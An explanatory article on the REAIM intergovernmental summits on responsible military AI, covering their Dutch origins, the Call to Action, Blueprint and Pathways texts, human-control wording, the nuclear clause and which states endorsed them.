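# The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain

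## What the REAIM summits are and how they came about

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of intergovernmental summits on the military use of artificial intelligence. The Netherlands started the series in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The next two summits took place in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. A fourth is due in Nairobi in April 2027. Each summit so far has produced a text on how armed forces should develop and use AI: the Call to Action in The Hague, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul and Pathways to Action in A Coruña. States may endorse these texts to give them political support, but endorsement creates no legal duty.

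### Why the summits cover more than weapons

Before 2023, diplomats discussing AI in war focused mainly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They met in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision, as Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* explains.

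Armed forces also use AI for much besides autonomous weapons. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists the applications that officials and experts raised in talks before the Seoul summit. They include surveillance, electronic warfare, cyber operations, training, predictive maintenance, back-office work and decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data or recommends actions, such as targets, to a person who decides. A drone that finds and strikes a vehicle on its own is an autonomous weapon, but a program that sorts through drone footage and gives an officer a list of vehicles to strike is a decision-support system, even if the officer has very little time to check the list. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians,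 applies to the attack in either case, but the CCW expert group's mandate covers only autonomous weapons.

In July 2022 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers set out the scope of the planned summit in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament (*Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2022). They wanted to discuss the use of force together with the preparation and decision-making that lead up to it, and to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, from research to use in the field. They also promised that the summit would take no decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. REAIM participants do discuss such weapons, but formal negotiations on them remain in the CCW.

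### From a Dutch motion to a summit

The series goes back to a Dutch parliamentary debate about nuclear missiles. In the spring of 2019 the Tweede Kamer debated the announcement by the United States and Russia that they would leave the INF Treaty, which had banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. On 24 April eight members tabled a motion that does not mention AI, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s.* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019). They warned that new technology would bring cheap, easily made weapons able to kill on an enormous scale, and that existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They asked the government to work with like-minded countries to press for a treaty or other binding international rules on such weapons. The house adopted the motion on 14 May with only one party against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties*, 2019).

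Two and a half years later the government turned it into a plan for a conference on AI, which foreign minister Ben Knapen announced in October 2021 in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021). Parliament had asked for a treaty or other binding rules, but Knapen wrote only of a concrete step towards international agreements on "normative frameworks", based on existing law.

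In his letter, Knapen also explained the reasons for the conference's design. He wanted agreements that reached beyond governments because most AI is developed in the civilian sector and Dutch companies needed a level playing field with foreign ones. He wanted to bring in states beyond the usual like-minded ones because he thought agreements on military AI would be more effective with more support. He also wanted the Netherlands to keep its technological edge and use AI for its own defence.

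Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave that last motive more weight. By January 2023, the ministers were saying in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) that the summit should both show why armed forces need AI and secure safeguards for humanitarian law. Knapen's successor, Hoekstra (2023), told the closing session in The Hague that the work differed from traditional arms control and was "much more about risk management".

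In December 2025, Dutch ministers still traced REAIM to the 2019 motion in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The motion is an odd origin for a series of voluntary texts. After the first summit, the ministers argued in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) that effective international regulation needs a broad global dialogue first.

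South Korea was willing to co-host when the Netherlands approached it, according to the January 2023 letter. *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes the series as a joint initiative, which somewhat overstates South Korea's role at the start. South Korea's interest is easier to see from 2024, when it hosted the summit. The foreign ministry then presented the event as part of President Yoon Suk Yeol's bid to lead on global AI governance and to make the country a "global pivotal state", according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report carried by Daum. These aims are compatible with a real concern about military AI, but they are about national standing, and almost any well-attended summit would also serve them.

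### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The hosts counted attendance differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The Dutch ministers reported both the number of countries participants came from and the number of government delegations. The South Korean foreign ministry reported the number of countries, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine *Revista Española de Defensa*, reported the number of delegations.

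| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries; 80 government delegations |
| Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom | 1,952 people from 96 countries |
| A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | Spain, supported by the Netherlands and South Korea | More than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations |

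As part of the preparations for the first summit, fifty experts attended a workshop at a naval site in Amsterdam in the autumn of 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Expert workshop on responsible use of AI in military systems*. The summit took place at the World Forum in The Hague. The organisers linked the plenary sessions with a fictional film in which armed forces used AI for surveillance and data analysis, and panels debated the dilemmas it raised. The ministers counted more than 45 smaller sessions alongside the plenaries, on subjects such as drone swarms, bias, and AI in nuclear command and control. AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) reported that the Dutch had not invited Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. Before the summit closed, the Dutch government announced an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), and South Korea offered to host the next summit.

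In Seoul the foreign and defence ministries again organised the event together, under the theme "Responsible AI for a Safer Tomorrow" (The Korea Times, 2024). The number of co-hosts grew from one to four, and 38 ministerial-level officials attended. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told the ministerial meeting that choosing not to deploy an AI system can also have serious consequences for armed forces, a point critics of military AI tend to overlook.

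Spain wanted its summit to turn earlier principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to *Summit 2026*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Bad weather kept the defence minister, Margarita Robles, from the opening and the foreign minister from the whole summit, so a general and a senior diplomat stood in at the opening and the close. Total attendance was about half that of the earlier summits. The weather may also have contributed to this, but the number of delegations stayed about the same, which suggests that most of the drop of a thousand was in people who were not representing governments.

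REAIM is separate from the better-known AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, nine months after the meeting in The Hague. The declaration governments agreed there in November deals with the safety of highly capable general-purpose models and has no provisions on military use.

### Who attends, who speaks and who writes the text

Diplomats call REAIM a "1.5-track" process. Track 1 means talks between governments, and the extra half refers to participants from outside government. In The Hague, various institutions ran public panels on both days, while representatives of 80 states met separately behind closed doors on the second day.

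Experts and "other interested parties" from anywhere in the world could sign up online for the open part of the 2023 summit, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022). Outside organisations ran most of the smaller sessions, and opponents of the project spoke as well as supporters. Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross presented their positions on autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether "responsible AI" as an approach could prevent unethical military uses at all.

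The open part of a REAIM summit is partly a seminar and partly a trade fair. TU Delft's *Research for responsible AI in the military domain* describes a forum for academics that the university's ethicists organised. Participants argued that regulation after the fact would not be enough, and that developers need to validate and test systems in many environments because responsibility and liability depend on context. Companies came to exhibit. The Hague had a "Responsible Innovation Hub" for demonstrations, and in A Coruña the state-owned shipbuilder Navantia showed a digital system for running services aboard ships. UNIDIR (2026) reports that, after a closed meeting with industry representatives in A Coruña, it and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines there for companies that make military AI.

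The host government, rather than any of these groups, controls the drafting of the summit text. For the Call to Action, the Dutch had begun detailed talks with 17 countries by July 2022, and they also drew on conversations with companies, academics and civil society. South Korea held online consultations on a draft of the Blueprint. Some states took part and welcomed the opportunity, but a few told UNIDIR that they first saw the text at the summit (Afina, 2026, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*). Endorsement can require clearance from several ministries, so a government that receives the text on the day may be unable to endorse it even if it agrees with all of it.

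The host also decides which governments to invite, and a few states asked how it chooses them. Others reported that parallel invitations to different ministries had caused friction at home, or that visa problems and the reliance on English had made it harder to take part. A significant number of states said they would rather hold formal talks at the UN, where the rules of procedure are known in advance. But many participants valued REAIM because they could discuss the subject without negotiating, and with companies present. Some also conceded that a host who invites too many comments on a draft may be unable to reconcile them.

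### The regional consultations

Between the summits in The Hague and Seoul, the Dutch and South Korean governments held five regional consultations in 2024: in Singapore on 27 February, in Istanbul on 23 May, online for Europe and North America on 30 May, in Nairobi on 6 June and in Santiago on 14 June. Singapore, Turkey, Kenya and Chile co-hosted the meetings in their countries. The Singapore meeting drew defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, according to RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024).

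Before each in-person meeting, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based organisation, ran a one-day forecasting exercise. Participants worked through situations such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad or making military decisions under time pressure when tensions are high. Officials then compared national policies and discussed how humanitarian law applies to military AI in their region. Afina, who attended all five consultations, found wide agreement on compliance with international law, on the human element as a basis for accountability, and on the need to build expertise in states that lack it. States differed on which risks to prioritise and what the process should lead to. In Latin America, the organisers widened the subject to include policing, border security and organised crime, since those are the region's main security concerns.

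South Korea used the results of the consultations in writing the Blueprint. The consultations' influence on national policy is harder to establish. Participants in the 2025 African consultation said that many of the continent's strategies on military AI had emerged in 2024 and 2025, and they credited the earlier round of talks. But these participants had chosen to attend, South Korea and Spain funded the study, and governments had other reasons to write AI strategies in those years. It is clearer that states kept taking part even when they disliked the result, since many that did not endorse the Blueprint returned for later consultations.

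Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised a second round in 2025, with meetings in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. UNIDIR added a tabletop exercise in which participants had to buy AI systems for a fictional armed force, use them and respond when something went wrong. The last meeting, for Latin America and the Caribbean, ended on 9 December, eight weeks before the summit in A Coruña, which left the region little time to influence the Spanish text.

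### Nairobi, April 2027

In June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced at a conference in Geneva that Kenya would host the 2027 summit. He spoke on behalf of the defence minister, Soipan Tuya. Kenya had already hosted both African consultations and co-hosted the Seoul summit. It will be the first African host and the first from the Global South, according to *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026).

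The dates, 14 and 15 April 2027, were announced in October. According to Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026), the organisers want to focus on putting commitments into practice, above all by building national capabilities and preparing institutions, and Thigo expects the location to bring African views more directly into the debate. Later that month, Kenya's Ministry of Defence reported in *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security* on a preparatory event that Kenya had hosted at the UN with South Korea and the Netherlands. Some states had complained in the 2025 consultations that REAIM was Western-led. Having Kenya as host partly answers that complaint, though much will depend on how early Kenya circulates its draft and to whom.

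## The hosts' approach: three voluntary texts and what they ask

The hosts' first argument for voluntary principles is speed. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), Hoekstra warned that "we will regret it later" if countries did not agree on frameworks for military AI now. A treaty can take many years to negotiate, and governments then have to ratify it. The REAIM hosts produced three texts in three years, and each could build on the one before. In paragraph 18 of the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024), endorsing states call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance that can keep pace with the technology.

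Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, compared the situation with 1995, when states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them. The comparison supports the hosts' case for acting early but not their choice of voluntary texts, since the 1995 ban is a binding protocol. That ban also covered a single weapon, whereas armed forces already use AI for many purposes, most of which the hosts want to keep. A ban would not suit uses such as scheduling aircraft repairs.

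The hosts' second argument is that voluntary principles can cover more uses of AI than a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty needs to define an autonomous weapon, and it would not cover anything outside that definition. States can agree that armed forces should test their AI systems and train the people who use them without first agreeing on a definition.

Third, Knapen argues that AI comes mainly from the civilian sector, which the REAIM Call to Action acknowledges in paragraph 17, and that companies are not parties to treaties. Paragraph 5 of the REAIM Pathways to Action describes the summits' mix of participants as their "distinct added value". Officials in the 2025 regional consultations told Afina that contact with industry showed them the state of the technology and let them discuss principles with the people who would have to build them into systems.

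Voluntary texts also let states with different ideas of "responsible" AI endorse the same wording. Some states told Afina that responsibility means preventing AI from making armed forces more lethal. Others thought that, given the nature of modern warfare, adopting AI was the responsible thing to do, provided it complied with international law. Paragraph 8 of the Call to Action accommodates both views. In it, states recognise that adopting AI too late may bring a military disadvantage and adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

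### From recognising risks to keeping records

According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), the participants in The Hague wanted to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda. The text suits that modest aim. In the first 16 of its 25 paragraphs, states mostly recognise opportunities, risks and gaps in their own knowledge. They admit in paragraph 3 that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" the consequences of military AI. The remaining nine paragraphs contain the call itself. The most concrete request to governments is an invitation, in paragraph 19, to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. Paragraph 23 encourages companies to share good practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

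In a published speech, South Korea's foreign ministry presented the Blueprint as a "collective answer" to this call. Lee, reporting for Reuters, described its guidelines as more practical. Its 20 paragraphs are also more specific about where the dangers lie. Paragraph 4 lists five kinds of use that may have a high impact and deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations.

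Paragraph 9 lists six principles:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centred.
- Armed forces must apply AI in accordance with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer this responsibility to machines.
- Safeguards should make systems reliable and reduce malfunctions, unintended consequences and bias.
- People must stay appropriately involved in the development, deployment and use of AI.
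- Relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs.

In paragraph 11, states encourage the development of effective legal review procedures. A legal review determines, before an armed force uses a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. States party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already carry out these reviews. The verb "commit" occurs three times in the numbered paragraphs (10, 16 and 20), and each time states commit to more discussion or cooperation.

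By 2025 many officials wanted to move beyond principles, but they disagreed about how. Some told Afina that the next text should stay fairly general, while others thought only a detailed one would help national governments. Spain's text, the Pathways, leans towards detail. Most of its 28 paragraphs concern practice, and paragraphs 13 to 21 set out steps for national governments. States should consider assessing the legal, humanitarian and operational risks of a system before using it, and update the assessment as conditions change (14). They should promote testing against defined uses (15), carry out legal reviews (16), and keep audit trails and a mechanism for reporting incidents (18). An audit trail records how a system was built, changed and used, so that investigators can later reconstruct what went wrong. Paragraph 21 encourages each government to name a focal point, such as a "Chief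 Responsible AI Officer".

Paragraph 23 proposes voluntary confidence-building measures between states, including sharing national policies and methods of legal review, holding joint exercises, visiting one another's research centres and considering arrangements for communicating in a crisis. All of this comes under paragraph 7, in which states "invite" governments and others to act "as applicable". An endorsing government can therefore leave out a step without contradicting the text, and this flexibility allowed the text to include so much detail.

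Paragraph 11 of the Pathways also raises a subject absent from the earlier texts. States say that capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking that systems are reliable and secure, and they name artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as possible cases. The first term usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and the second means AI that far exceeds them. The REAIM (2026) programme for A Coruña devoted the opening plenary to general intelligence, human control and "agentics", meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence. The Pathways text says only that it is critical to anticipate such advances, and does not say what an armed force should do if it can no longer test its systems adequately.

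### Human oversight, control and involvement

The wording on the human role changed at each summit. In paragraph 12 of the Call to Action, states reiterate the importance of "human oversight", bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. Oversight could mean little more than watching a system and being able to step in. In paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint, states go further and call for appropriate measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Control suggests that a person determines whether and how force is used, but "appropriate measures" leaves each state to decide what this requires.

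Paragraph 12 of the Pathways calls for human involvement that is "appropriate" to the circumstances. The factors to weigh include the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and the training and fatigue of the people using it. The Pathways drops the earlier phrase about control over the use of force, and uses "control" only in "loss of control", as a risk, and in the military expression "command and control".

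The 2026 wording on the use of force is therefore weaker. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the main report of the expert commission launched in The Hague, quotes a May 2025 draft from the CCW expert group that combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgment & control". Diplomats therefore already had a phrase that allowed for context and kept control. However, the Pathways is firmer than its predecessors on decision-support systems, since paragraph 12 states that they should support human judgement and not replace it.

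Officials in the regional consultations had asked when a human role is necessary in the sequence of steps leading to an attack, and whether merely "pressing a button" counts as one. The list of factors gives a conscientious commander points to consider, but it does not answer either question.

### The nuclear clause

Of the three texts, only the Blueprint mentions nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5, states call it "especially crucial" that humans keep control of, and stay involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a state's decisions on using nuclear weapons. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) presented this as agreement that humans should make the key decisions on using such weapons, but the clause covers more than those decisions. "Informing" a decision would plausibly include early-warning analysis of whether missiles are on their way, and "executing"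 it would include relaying and carrying out the launch order.

The clause covers only "critical" actions, and it does not bar AI from early warning or nuclear command as long as people retain control. The same paragraph states that the clause is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

Spain and its co-hosts do not appear to have explained publicly why the Pathways has no such clause. Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), think the reason is that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They point to a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on. This can be only part of the reason, because the United States had endorsed the Blueprint with the clause in it, and GC REAIM counts France, China, Russia,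 the United Kingdom and the United States as already committed to human control over nuclear use. However, the US government had changed since the Seoul summit, so Harjani and Liu may be right about 2026.

Some Latin American and Caribbean states, whose region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, had the opposite concern. They told Afina that the Blueprint's language might legitimise nuclear weapons. Leaving the clause out would have removed an obstacle to their endorsement. Officials from other regions, though, saw the link between AI and nuclear weapons as a "low hanging fruit" for informal talks at REAIM. Without an account from the drafters, it is impossible to say which consideration mattered more, or whether Spain simply wanted to avoid the argument.

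The Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear weapons still stands, although the 2026 Pathways omits it. Paragraph 7 of the Pathways builds on both earlier texts, and a state that endorsed the Blueprint does not withdraw its support by endorsing the Pathways. But a state that endorses only the Pathways does not explicitly support human control over nuclear weapons.

### A hypothetical targeting tool

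Suppose an army buys software that combines drone footage with intercepted phone calls and recommends targets to a commander. During an offensive, it recommends 60 targets in an hour, so the commander has an average of one minute to approve or reject each one. The table shows what the texts would ask of the state using the software, with paragraph numbers in brackets.

| | Call to Action | Blueprint | Pathways |
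|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | Humans remain responsible (6) and exercise oversight despite limited time (12) | Humans remain responsible (9c) and appropriately involved, with measures on control over force (9e) | The software supports the commander's judgement without replacing it (12) |
| Training | Users understand the system and its possible biases (13) | Users can understand, explain and trace its outputs (9f) | Users receive structured training before operational use (13) |
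| Checks before use | The state recognises the need to assess risks (7) | The state establishes safeguards (9d) and develops legal review procedures (11) | The state considers a risk assessment (14), promotes testing (15) and conducts legal reviews (16) |
| Records | No specific request | Outputs are traceable (9f) | The state keeps audit trails and reports incidents (18) |

A state that followed the Pathways closely would run this system much more carefully than one that followed only the Call to Action. It would know how often the software had been wrong in tests, and it could investigate a strike that went wrong. But it might avoid the legal review, since paragraph 16 covers "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" and a government could argue that a program that only makes recommendations is none of these.

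None of the texts forbids the software or sets a threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for the commander to examine each target. If a minute is too short to check whether civilians are in a building, the commander may breach humanitarian law by approving the strike, but that follows from the law and not from a REAIM text.

Participants in UNIDIR's tabletop exercise wanted the interface of such software to show the commander the presence of civilians and the estimated collateral damage. They also wanted terms clearly defined, so that a commander who sees a "success rate" knows what counts as success and which data the estimate draws on. Paragraphs 19 and 27 of the Pathways come closest to addressing this. Paragraph 19 mentions interface design among the ways to ensure accountability, and paragraph 27 invites companies to address such design problems early.

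### How the Blueprint compares with NATO's principles

NATO had already adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Most of paragraph 9 of the Blueprint matches these principles, including its requirements on law, human responsibility and traceable outputs, though it treats bias under reliability instead of separately. NATO's principles do not include the Blueprint's call for AI to be "ethical and human-centric".

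Governability has no full counterpart in the Blueprint. NATO uses the term for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Blueprint covers part of this in its paragraphs on safeguards against malfunctions (9d) and human involvement (9e). None of the three REAIM texts mentions switching a system off, though control over the use of force arguably implies being able to do so. The Pathways refers only to "decommissioning", the retirement of a system at the end of its life. This gap is surprising because deactivation is easy to understand and participants in the tabletop exercise asked for "kill switches".

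The gap matters less for NATO members, which also have the alliance's six principles, all of which NATO restated in its revised AI strategy. Other states that rely on the Blueprint would have to add the requirement themselves.

### The Global Commission and "Responsible by Design"

The former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun chairs GC REAIM, which has 17 other commissioners, including lawyers, ethicists, engineers and specialists in military strategy. Stuart Russell joined despite the doubts about "responsible AI" he had voiced in The Hague. Another commissioner, Michael Horowitz, is a political scientist who had worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon. A further 31 experts advised the commissioners. The commissioners state that the report is their independent judgement, though the foreign or defence ministries of several REAIM hosts commented on drafts.

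The commission argues above all that developers should address legal and ethical requirements from the start, because the soldiers who receive a finished system may be unable to correct its flaws. It describes techniques such as "hard choice flagging", in which software identifies decisions where no option is clearly better and passes them to a person. The commission based its advice on three principles: compliance with international law, structured design and testing throughout a system's life, and support for the people who must make informed decisions about it.

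Its five core recommendations are more ambitious in places than anything in the summit texts:

1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that humans control the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, backed by training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent international dialogue that includes industry and civil society, with a yearly REAIM meeting as a possible starting point.
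5. Create a central network of experts to help states build knowledge and skills.

The second recommendation is not entirely clear, because the commission adds that states could pursue it through national policy declarations, which do not normally bind anyone else. Elsewhere the commission proposes a legally binding agreement to prevent incidents involving military AI. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft after a series of accidents.

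In paragraph 4 of the Pathways, states "take note" of the report, a cautious diplomatic phrase. According to RSIS, states took up two of the five core recommendations, the first and the third. Harjani and Liu suggest that states were wary of the cost of a permanent dialogue and an expert network. The RSIS count leaves out the commission's more detailed advice, much of which appears in some form in the Pathways, including audit trails, incident reporting and risk assessments before use. These are ordinary practices in safety-critical engineering, so the drafters need not have taken them from the commission. States accepted measures that each government can carry out alone and left out those that would need a new agreement or institution. The binding incidents agreement has only a weak equivalent in paragraph 23, under which states may consider ways to communicate in a crisis.

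### The institutes behind the texts

Three research institutes have supplied much of the expertise around REAIM. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, runs the commission's secretariat at the request of the Dutch foreign ministry. It also organised a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, the day before the summit in A Coruña (HCSS, 2026). Participants applied a common management tool, a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, to each stage in the life of a military AI system. The chart helps trace accountability from the developer to the commander, which the summit texts call for without explaining how to do it.

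UNIDIR had been advising the host governments since well before 2023. Microsoft, Hitachi America and others contributed to the guidelines for companies that it launched in A Coruña. In February 2026 it was still looking for companies to help develop the guidelines, and it assured them that taking part would not imply endorsement or any binding commitment.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Swiss foreign ministry ran a session in The Hague on AI in nuclear forces (SIPRI, 2023). SIPRI reported that it also held sessions in Seoul on military decision-making, bias and export controls, and that its researchers presented a toolkit in A Coruña for keeping people in charge of the use of force. SIPRI (2026), which examines how armed forces buy AI, recommends that governments use procurement to put their commitments into effect, for example through the requirements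 they set for a system. A defence ministry could write the audit trails of paragraph 18 into a contract without waiting for another summit, and the supplier would be legally required to provide them. This is probably the most direct way for a voluntary text to bind a company.

The people involved overlap a good deal. Afina, who wrote UNIDIR's reports on the consultations, is also in the commission's expert group, as is SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin. This continuity helps officials who change posts every few years. But it also means that much of the published evidence on how governments use the REAIM texts comes from people who helped develop the process.

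## Who endorsed, and why the United States, China and Russia stand apart

About 60 states endorsed each of the first two summit texts, but only 35 endorsed the Pathways to Action before the A Coruña summit closed.

| Summit | Represented | Endorsements | Share endorsing on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 government delegations | 57 to more than 60, depending on the source and date | About three quarters |
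| Seoul, 2024 | 96 countries | 61 on the day | Just under two thirds |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 delegations | 35 on the day; 45 by July 2026 | About two fifths |

The figures are approximate. The total of more than 60 for The Hague comes from Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. In *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, Lee rounded the Seoul total to 60 and added that roughly 30 more states had sent a government representative without endorsing. That implies about 90 official delegations, so the share that endorsed was probably closer to two thirds. For A Coruña, Waldersee (2026) reported 85 countries in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, while Ermert (2026) reported 80 in *Artificial Intelligence*. On either figure, fewer than half endorsed on the day.

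The count of 45 states comes from the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Ten of them endorsed late, after having up to five months to decide, so 35 is the fairer number to compare with Seoul's 61. Some of the ten may have been late only because they needed clearance from their ministries, a difficulty officials had raised in the regional consultations.

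### A mostly European list

Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 31 are European, if one counts Turkey, Georgia and Armenia. Canada is the only North American state. The other 13 are spread thinly:

- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Africa:** Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal
- **Latin America:** Chile, Ecuador and Panama

Morocco is the only Arab state among them. Five of the 13 (Chile, Kenya, Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea) had hosted a regional consultation, as had Turkey. Hosting may have made these governments more supportive, or the organisers may have chosen hosts that were already sympathetic.

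India, Israel and Brazil did not endorse the Pathways. Brazil's absence is the most surprising, because Brazil sponsored the draft of the first UN resolution on military AI, the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Of the draft's 22 sponsors, only Brazil and the United States did not endorse the Pathways.

Five members of the European Union also did not endorse the text: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia. Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to endorse it. This could apply to Poland and the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia. But Finland, Norway and Romania endorsed the text despite having similar reasons to stay close to the United States. None of the five appears to have explained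 its decision publicly.

Another explanation, which Afina gave Waldersee, is that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Her UNIDIR colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had told Lee in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" might put many countries off. Kenya will want to know which explanation is right before it drafts the next text, because more general wording could win back governments that disliked the detail but would do little for those worried about their relations with Washington.

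Some states outside the list object to the idea of "responsible" AI. They have said so mainly at the UN, about resolutions sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of what they think of the REAIM texts. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of a debate in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Mexico complained that the sponsors had decided in advance what "responsible" meant. It also objected to presenting talks between small groups of like-minded countries as inclusive, and wanted clearer language on human control. Iran defended every state's right to develop the technology, called the notion of "responsible" AI ambiguous and restrictive, and said that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. Both countries distrust the hosts' vocabulary because it leaves the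 meaning of "responsible" open, which suits some other governments.

India voted for the UN resolution but rejected its references to human rights law, arguing that humanitarian law governs armed conflict. This may not be why India stayed off Spain's list of endorsing states.

### Three powers, three records

The United States, China and Russia have each taken a different path since 2023.

| | United States | China | Russia |
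|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No invitation |
| UN military AI resolution, November 2025 | Voted against | Voted for | Voted against |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | No invitation |
| UN meeting in Geneva, June 2026 | Stayed away | Attended | Attended |

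China endorsed the Call to Action, as Reuters reported in 2023 and 2024, and declined only the Blueprint. Some reports get this wrong, including one by Waldersee, also for Reuters, that describes the endorsers of both texts as "excluding China".

### The United States: from sponsor to opponent

On the second day of the Hague summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary measures that it then revised with other governments. Under the final version, from November 2023, states should carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train personnel, and test systems against well-defined uses. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, a safeguard that no REAIM text explicitly includes. More than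 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

For two years the American and Dutch efforts supported each other. The United States endorsed both REAIM texts, and co-sponsored and voted for the 2024 UN resolution. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has since suspended work on the Political Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), despite considerable support for the text among like-minded states.

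The administration gave its reasons in November 2025, when it voted against the second UN resolution. Its representative told the committee that letting the UN decide how AI develops would hold back innovation and amount to "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The United States thought the resolution could lead to a global regime that centrally controlled the technology and US forces. The representative added that the United States was already the "gold standard" for military AI, as the first country whose armed forces had issued a policy on autonomy in weapons and adopted ethical principles for AI.

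This greatly exaggerated what the resolution did, since its main new element was three days of informal talks. But the American worry about where such talks might lead had some basis. The Dutch representative told the same meeting that the sponsors proposed to go step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint". Just Security reports that most states at the talks in June 2026 wanted a new UN process on military AI. Still, a working group that makes recommendations would be far from controlling any country's armed forces.

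The sovereignty argument does not explain why the United States declined to endorse the Pathways in A Coruña, since the document creates no legal duties and REAIM is not a UN process. In the same speech in November, three months earlier, the United States had said that it welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. Waldersee's report contains no American explanation for the refusal. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the UN vote with President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI. A government with that aim might well avoid voluntary commitments too, but this is an inference from its general policy.

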